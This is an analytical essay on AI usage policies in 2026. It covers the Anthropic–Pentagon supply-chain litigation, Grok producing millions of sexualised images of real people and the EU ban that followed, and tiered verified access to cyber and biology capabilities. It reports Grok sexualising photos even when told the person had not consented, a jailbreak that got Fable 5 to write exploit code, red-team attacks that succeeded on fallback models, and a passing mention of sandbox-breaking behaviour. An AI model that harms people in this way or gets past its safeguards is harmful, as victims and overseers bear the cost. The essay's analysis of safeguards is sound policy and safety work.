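The government's case was partly about who makes military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeal ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael also raised doubts in a memorandum about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. He cited Anthropic's refusal, its ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights, and an occasion when one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode with the contractor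 was a misunderstanding.

Anthropic replied that it accepted the department's authority over military decisions and had never objected to any particular operation. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill without human control, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the department move to another supplier if the department wanted one.

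Both sides had reasonable arguments. An army cannot plan around a tool if it fears the supplier may withdraw it while it is in use, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how to fight. But the promise to use a model only lawfully offers little protection where the law does not yet address what the model can do. A supplier also has reason to say when its product is unfit for a purpose, as the maker of any other weapon component would.

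The department had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that the California court had provisionally blocked one designation on 26 March and that the government had appealed. The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which on 8 April refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the department obtained AI during an active war.

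On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had backed away from the idea that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, which Lin attributed to the company's public criticism of the government. She found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for protected speech, and that the designation also violated the procurement law it was based on. The department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which she thought was inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

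Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority applied a 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no switch for turning Claude off, but it shaped the model's behaviour by training each new version, and the department could not keep using an old version indefinitely. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

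The two rulings differ more on the facts than on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the other, narrower law. But Lin saw the events of the same few weeks as punishment for criticism, while the majority saw them as a failed negotiation.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have limited the 2018 law to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think it covered a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked, and she warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being deemed a security threat. Her objection is strong because every AI developer shapes its models through training, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any developer that refuses a term the department considers essential.

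Neither court held that the department could ignore a usage policy it had accepted, or that it had to accept one. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. A private policy therefore binds a government much as it binds a company, for as long as both parties want the contract. A company that dislikes Anthropic's terms can switch suppliers, but the department could also exclude Anthropic from its contractors' work on department systems.

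Other providers still set written limits for state customers. OpenAI requires those it approves for national security work to preserve human judgement over the use of force, and it restricts the use of its tools for mass domestic surveillance. Its published policy does not specify what would happen if the department insisted on a lawful use that broke these rules.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Until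 it does, Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law.

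## 2026: sexualised images of real people and the EU ban

A usage policy does not protect people if the provider's own product does what the policy forbids. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people when its sister company, the social network X, released a Grok image-editing feature on 29 December 2025. The feature worked as intended, altering photographs as users instructed, and The Independent reports that this included sexualising the people in them.

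Users could tag Grok under someone else's post and ask it to change the photograph in that post. Grok replied publicly, so the person in the photograph and anyone else reading the conversation could see the result.

### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the first eleven days. Using AI-assisted analysis, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Of these, 101 appeared to show children. From this sample, CCDH estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives an average of 190 sexualised images a minute.

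The New York Times separately estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. It ran 525,000 of Grok's posts through one AI model that detected women and another that classified images as sexual or not, and reporters then checked a selection by hand. The two estimates agree fairly well, at no fewer than 200,000 images a day for the newspaper and about 270,000 for CCDH, which also counted images of men and children.

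With a sample this large, chance could shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so it could range from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 by chance. What the software counted as sexualised is a bigger source of uncertainty. CCDH also did not assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out, so the estimate of 3 million images does not show how many victims or crimes there were.

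Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the figure is an extrapolation and doesn't justify "at least". Still, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, had discovered criminal imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok.

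### A paywall, then a block

On 9 January 2026, Grok began telling people who asked it to edit an image that the feature was limited to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had by then found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour.

The restriction covered less than the message suggested. Belanger (2026), in *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing*, criticised other news outlets for accepting the chatbot's claim. Mashable's *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns* quotes The Verge's finding that Grok had stopped making free images in public replies, but any X user could still use the editing tools another way. The separate Grok app also remained free, according to TechSpot. News reports described a noticeable fall in explicit images from Grok on X, though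 some of that fall may only reflect people making them privately instead.

Even a complete paywall would have suited this problem poorly. Subscribers have to give a name and payment details, which may deter some people and help the police find others. But identity checks help most when an output is legitimate for some users, and a subscription doesn't give anyone the right to a sexual image of a stranger.

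On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying users. TechSpot mentions reports that the block was easy to bypass, and Engadget reported that the standalone app still undressed people in photographs. Reuters also found that Grok produced sexualised images even when users said the person shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

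The Reuters finding is the most damaging of the three. A model usually cannot determine whether the person in a photograph has consented, but in these tests the users said that the person had not, and Grok still complied. A model can refuse such a request without guessing at the context, and developers know how to train models to do so.

xAI could close an account under its usage policy only after someone had made an image, and by then the image was usually public. Of these measures, only a block during generation can spare the victim entirely, and X added one 16 days after launching the feature.

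Marking the images as AI-generated would have made almost no difference to the victims, who objected to the images themselves. Few viewers can have mistaken them for real photographs, since they appeared in replies from an account everyone knew was a chatbot. The EU has fully required machine-readable marks since the day its ban on these systems took effect, but such a mark might at most help an investigator show which generator made a picture.

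### What the EU banned

The European Parliament approved the ban in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, and it has applied since 2 December. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden practices:

- Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent.
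- Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Consent is irrelevant here, but there are exceptions where national law provides a defence, for example for police investigations and for testing whether a system complies with the ban.

Read alone, these points could outlaw most image generators, since a general-purpose model can often be made to produce such a picture. A further paragraph, (1a), therefore limits what a provider may not put on the market to two kinds of system. One is a system intended to make the forbidden material, such as an app sold for undressing people in photographs. The other is a system that meets all of these conditions:

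1. Its design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
2. A user can get that output without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Suppose a company sells a photo editor that lets online shops change the clothes on a fashion model. The same function could undress someone, so the forbidden output is foreseeable, and a tester can probably reproduce it. The company may keep the function, but it needs safeguards. The regulation's preamble suggests training the AI model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs with classifiers, looking for patterns of abuse and acting on complaints. The company has probably complied if it does this well and someone gets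 a forbidden image only by rewriting the software, but probably not if ordinary users get one by rewording the request, because rewording is foreseeable.

The ban therefore makes a missing safeguard a legal fault in the product, even when the product does what its user wants. Legislators could not sensibly write a similar rule for phishing emails, because a phishing email may be identical to an innocent one.

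It is less clear how good the safeguards must be. Article 5 requires them to prevent the output "reliably", while the preamble accepts measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The difference matters at Grok's scale. If people made 3 million forbidden requests, a filter that stopped 99% of them would still let 30,000 images through. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The guidelines may settle how many failures a provider can have before its safeguards count as inadequate.

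### Consent, exposure and fines

Consent must be explicit, freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must cover the generation or manipulation itself. Agreeing to be photographed, or posting a holiday picture, is not enough. A company may still sell a system designed to make intimate images of real people, but only if it has a reliable way to collect and prove each person's consent. Most general-purpose providers will find it easier to refuse all such requests, so some consenting adults will probably lose a lawful use.

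A separate clause allows ordinary retouching, such as brightening an intimate picture or replacing its background. A system does not breach point (ba) if it alters an existing intimate picture without exposing more of the person's intimate parts or changing the nature of any sexual activity shown. The clause does not apply to child sexual abuse material.

The ban is also narrower than many accounts suggest. It excludes cartoonish pictures, and partly nude ones that neither reveal intimate parts nor show sexual activity. It therefore does not cover images that put a real person in a bikini without their consent, which X's January block was meant to stop. The published estimates do not separate these images from more explicit ones, so it is unknown how many of the 3 million the ban would have covered. These exclusions make the rule easier to apply and protect clothing shops and artists, but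 they leave out a kind of humiliation that many of Grok's victims experienced.

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay up to €700 million, while a small app developer with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000. Undressing apps often come from small developers, for whom an order to leave the market may matter more than the fine.

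The ban on use applies to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Stanciuc's statement that the ban also covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose is therefore too broad. The case of a teenager who makes such an image of a classmate at home falls under national criminal law, which the regulation leaves in place.

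### American and British law

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated images that a reasonable viewer could not distinguish from real ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

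In Britain, sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime when the Grok images appeared. In February 2026, a new offence came into force for creating such an image of an adult or asking someone else to create one. The government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 also included an offence aimed at AI models built to produce child sexual abuse material, and in January 2026 ministers promised an offence aimed at nudification tools.

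| | EU ban | Take It Down Act | British law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the image | Forbidden for professional users | Not covered | A crime |
| Publishing it | Left to other laws | A crime | A crime |
| Supplying the tool | Forbidden if built for the purpose or poorly safeguarded | Not covered | Offences aimed at tools built for the purpose |
| Deadline for removal | None | 48 hours | 48 hours |

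*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the American and British 48-hour rules with the EU's lack of a fixed deadline. A deadline helps someone whose picture is spreading, but the 48 hours start only when the victim finds and reports the picture. At Grok's average rate in those eleven days, users would have made about 550,000 more sexualised images in any 48 hours. The American law also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful. An unsure platform therefore has good reason to take an image down, and someone could exploit this to suppress a legitimate picture.

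The British offence of creating such images covers even those that the maker never shares, but the police can enforce it only if they learn that the image exists. It works best by deterring people who would otherwise think they were doing nothing illegal. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading on their platforms.

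### Open weights and offshore sites

None of these laws does much about a model that someone runs at home. A developer that publishes an image model's weights in the EU has to consider the foreseeability test. But under the preamble, the corrections expected after release depend on what is reasonable given how the developer released the system. One example in the preamble is open-source releases, which nobody can withdraw once they are published.

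What developers of open models must do may depend largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Users of early Stable Diffusion could remove its filter by deleting a few lines of code. If regulators consider such a change significant, a developer could comply with a filter that anyone can delete. Otherwise, the developer would need to build safeguards into the weights, and users can often train those away. The ban plainly covers anyone who adapts an open model for undressing people and offers it to others, but the authorities can enforce it only if they can identify that person.

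Small websites, often run from outside the EU, present a similar problem. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites known for such material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report finding 50 members depicted on or associated with the sites, 46 of them women, which is about one in six of the Parliament's women. "Associated" is a broad category that includes old search results for pages that may never have held an image. The researchers found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, still online. Another 22 members appeared on what the researchers call gateway sites, where a page about the politician links directly to an undressing tool.

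They recommend that the ban cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, and that app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars be required to check whom they serve. Such checks are a sensible way to reach anonymous developers, because an app that is hard to find or pay for loses most of its customers, but they don't affect someone who runs a downloaded model on their own graphics card. The Commission has begun with the large distributors. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta to explain how people find nudification apps through their services and what they have done about it.

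### The investigations of X

Regulators have acted much more slowly than the images have spread. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X over Grok on 26 January 2026 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. At the time, the Commission saw no need for immediate measures because X had repeatedly adjusted its filters, according to heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. The investigation had produced no decision by 3 December. The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 is unrelated to these images. It concerned paid checkmarks and other transparency duties, as Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.

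Ofcom also opened an investigation in January. In October it began deciding whether X had broken its duty to protect people in Britain from illegal content. It had found that some users could reach pornography without verifying their age, a problem X has since corrected, but it had not yet ruled on the Grok images.

Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X filed under the Digital Services Act and found that none assessed Grok. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely related to it. She also asks whether Europe needs new rules or just better enforcement of those it has.

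The ban does add to the Digital Services Act, because it applies to the making of images and to small providers, whereas the Act's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms. But her doubt is well founded for X. When an AI system is embedded in a very large platform, the new regulation makes the platform's own risk assessment the starting point for supervision. The Commission can still investigate independently, and it would have to do so for Grok unless X starts including the chatbot in its reports.

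## 2026: verified access to cyber and biology capabilities

A provider can refuse every request to undress a stranger in an image, since hardly anyone has a good reason to ask. But a request to find software flaws may come from an intruder or from a security team that needs to find them first. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to answer such requests according to who was asking, much as Wybitul had proposed a year earlier.

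Providers could sell one model under different permissions because many of its safeguards are separate from the model. Classifiers check requests and answers, and the provider can relax them for some accounts. The provider can also fine-tune a second version that refuses less. Both methods are forms of structured access and depend on the provider hosting the model, because anyone with the weights could set their own permissions.

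### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could lead to a repair or a break-in. The company had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests and ran classifiers to detect suspicious activity, but it expected these safeguards to hinder some honest developers. Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer obstacles. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

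In April, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and adding more tiers. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), customers in the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work. The model could also examine a compiled program for flaws or malicious functions without the source code, which defenders often don't have. OpenAI first offered the model to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. It also gave government evaluators in the United States and Britain access to test the model's capabilities and safeguards.

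GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview for people who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the model was meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. For most security work, OpenAI recommended ordinary GPT-5.5 with trusted access.

### One question at three levels

OpenAI illustrates its three levels with a publicly known flaw in web software. The user asks for a proof of concept, a small program that shows how to exploit the flaw. A defender might use it to confirm that a repair works, and an intruder might use it to attack a company that has not made the repair.

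At the default level, the system flags the chat as a possible security risk and suggests applying for trusted access, or the model offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. A verified defender who makes the same request gets the program and a vulnerable test server to run it on. If the defender then asks for a test on a live system, GPT-5.5 offers only to help check systems the defender owns, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the live test and tries it on the test server.

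The outcome here depends on the account rather than the wording of the request. But in the request for a live test that OpenAI published, the user doesn't mention whether the system's owner agreed. An identity check can establish that someone works for a security firm, but not that a client hired the firm to attack a particular machine. OpenAI reserves this level of access for authorised work and adds stronger verification and monitoring. It acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission.

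### From Mythos Preview to Fable and Mythos

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software access to its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) later said the aim was to give them time to find and fix vulnerabilities before similar models reached everyone else.

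On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model (initially Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Mythos 5 had no such cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

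A legitimate user loses less from a fallback to a weaker model than from a refusal. The earlier calculations assumed that a blocked user got nothing, whereas a programmer who accidentally triggers Fable's classifier still gets an answer from a good model. An attacker may get an answer too, but it is limited by the weaker model's abilities and safeguards.

Anthropic had some evidence to support the biology restrictions. It asked the model to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The test covered one early step in a long process, and Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this context.

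For cybersecurity, Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until there are better checks on who is asking |
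| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing repairs, analysing malware | Allow, with some false alarms |

OpenAI's example request would probably count as high-risk dual use. A Fable user would get Opus's response, and a Mythos user with cyber access could get the proof of concept. Plain requests to look for flaws in source code are less restricted. Anthropic has allowed them at every access level, including the public one, since version 5.1, released on 1 September.

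In August, Anthropic gave Enterprise customers a way to use Mythos 5 without prompting it directly. Its Claude Security product has the model scan their code and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but customers can't ask the model for an exploit. This should make misuse harder, though Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere that people can sometimes build an exploit from a vulnerability report or a repair. The service is for code that the customer owns. Much of the world's software is open source, and anyone can download and submit it, so the service's safety depends partly on how well Anthropic checks ownership.

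Anthropic kept the arrangement of one model with two levels of safeguards in versions 5.1 and 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026; *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). By the release of version 5.2 on 9 November, organisations could apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives some idea of what a successful applicant gains. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on 1,829 publicly known vulnerabilities. Mythos found 89.6% of them, and Opus, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. The gap may be wider for unpublished flaws. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found.

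### What the companies check, log and can take back

OpenAI checks individuals' identities automatically and vets the organisations that apply for its more permissive models. Since 1 June, individual members who use those models have also had to turn on phishing-resistant account protections, though organisations can instead confirm that their own sign-in system has such protection. This rule addresses the problem Microsoft had with Storm-2139, where intruders used paying customers' stolen credentials. Anyone who takes over a verified account gets its owner's access, so accounts with more access are more attractive to thieves.

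Logging lets an investigator look for attacks spread over many requests, like the espionage campaign of 2025, but it is harder for companies to accept. OpenAI warned that its permissive models might not be fully available to customers whose requests it does not store, or to those who use the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI can see less about who is asking and why. At the June launch, Anthropic required all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic said version 5.1 responded to customers' complaints, including those about data retention.

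Verified users still have to follow OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission. At the trusted-access level, classifiers still block some of this activity, including credential theft and attacks on third parties' systems. If a customer breaks the rules, the provider can close the account or return it to the public tier. It can also withdraw a hosted model from everyone at once. However, the customer keeps any exploits they have already saved and still knows about any flaws they have learned of.

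Checks on customers also don't stop someone who gets in through another firm. Unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a supplier, even though Anthropic had limited the model to a small group of partners. Each company that handles such a model adds employees, contractors and passwords that the provider did not choose.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on both. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone.

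Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order was a response to a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, which researchers at Amazon had found. With the jailbreak, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It said the government's letter did not detail the concern, and argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It thought that no leading company could release a new model under that standard. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

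Anthropic's later tests supported the claim that little was at stake. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the marginal risk from this jailbreak was close to zero. Anthropic was testing its own defence, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and it named the other models, so others could repeat the comparison.

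The government still had reason to worry, because officials who learn that someone has bypassed the safeguards of an unusually capable hacking tool cannot immediately know what else the method makes possible. A short suspension while they find out is defensible, but an order without details is harder to defend because a company cannot fix a problem that nobody has described to it. Limiting the order to foreigners would also have done nothing to stop American criminals.

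On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique Amazon found. That figure covers only one known technique, so it does not estimate how many attacks the classifier stops in general.

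The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recalls that users thought Fable 5 had come back less intelligent. An outside benchmarking company found that the weights had not changed and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The restriction therefore made Fable 5 less useful to programmers in order to block something that, by Anthropic's account, weaker models would do anyway.

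The episode led Anthropic to propose a common scale for jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak counts as harmless regardless of the other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

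A shared scale would have let both sides in June argue about more than the word "jailbreak". But it shares a weakness with OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Both use existing tools as the baseline, and those tools improve with each new model, so a jailbreak that gives an attacker just as much help can be rated less serious every year.

### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A wider margin leaves less room for an attacker to disguise a request, and many successful jailbreaks reach only the harmless requests inside it. A wider margin also produces more false positives. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could release the model sooner.

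The company has reported the effects in several different units:

| Version | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Under 5% on average | Sessions in which the safeguards triggered |
| Fable 5, August | About 85% fewer for biology | Fallbacks in Anthropic's testing |
| Fable 5.1, September | Roughly 60% fewer for cybersecurity, for some users | Interventions per session |
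| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% fewer than 5.1 | Blocks in early testing |

If every session had 20 requests and fallbacks occurred at random, a fallback rate of 5% of sessions would mean about one request in 390. But fallbacks were not random, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. If 4% of sessions had been about biology and every one had triggered a fallback, the overall rate could still have been under 5%, even though biologists would hardly ever have gotten an answer from the model they were paying for.

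The August change was aimed at this group, or part of it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, used the new rules to produce training examples and retrained the classifier. People could then ask Fable about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also notes these exclusions. Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

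A better classifier can tell a patient's question from a virologist's, but it has much more trouble telling two virologists' questions apart, so Anthropic relies on verification for research that involves pathogens or toxins. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash.

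For version 5.1, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the 60% reduction in cyber interventions and an 85% reduction for medical and biology questions, which may be the August improvement reported again. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. According to Anthropic's system card, the classifiers produced fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

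Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 gives the clearest measure of how much the safeguards impair harmless work, because the two models have identical weights. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, paddo reports that the cyber safeguards lowered Fable's score by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A programmer doing similar work would have noticed the difference, though a novelist probably would not have.

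Pogorelec reports that in November, cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. If these two subjects made up nearly all blocks, the overall fall of 55% implies that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. This reduction can't be multiplied by the earlier ones to get a total since June, because they are measured in different units and from different starting points.

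None of the figures separates harmless requests from harmful ones, so a drop in blocks does not show that the classifiers still catch harmful requests. The classifier in the earlier example flags 99 harmful and 9,999 harmless requests. If an update cuts the harmless ones by 55%, total alarms fall by 54.5%. If it also makes the classifier miss half of the harmful requests it used to catch, total alarms fall by 55.0%, a difference too small to notice from the number of blocks alone.

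Evidence about missed attacks has to come from people who try to get past the safeguards. Before the June launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another tester sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. These are good results against known methods, but they are little evidence of how the safeguards handle an attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. The claim that version 5.2's safeguards are as strong as before comes from Anthropic itself.

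The fallback may be a weak point. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests on version 5.1 worked on the weaker model that answers after a fallback. This limits the attacker to what that model can do, but the weaker model also improves over time.

### Restrictions that users cannot see

Fable 5 also launched with safeguards against using it to develop advanced language models. These made the model less effective without triggering a fallback or notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and within 48 hours reversed its decision to hide them, according to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

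Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* usefully distinguishes these hidden limits from the visible cyber and biology filters. The filters seemed oversensitive, but Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent with its stated views. The hidden limits were damaging because researchers who didn't know they were getting worse answers could draw the wrong conclusions from an experiment. Without a notice, they also wouldn't know to complain, rephrase the request, apply for verification or try another company.

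### Who may defend themselves

Verified access gives private companies a say in who can use the best available defences. OpenAI says nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wants to rely on clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time. Such criteria protect applicants from a reviewer's whims, but OpenAI still writes them, and it chose a limited group of vetted customers for its most permissive models. Anthropic consults the US government as it expands access to Mythos, which gives an elected government some influence, although most of the world's defenders had no part in electing it.

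In June, when the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, only US organisations regained access, and other Glasswing partners had to wait. A hospital in another country might run the same vulnerable software as an American bank and face the same attackers.

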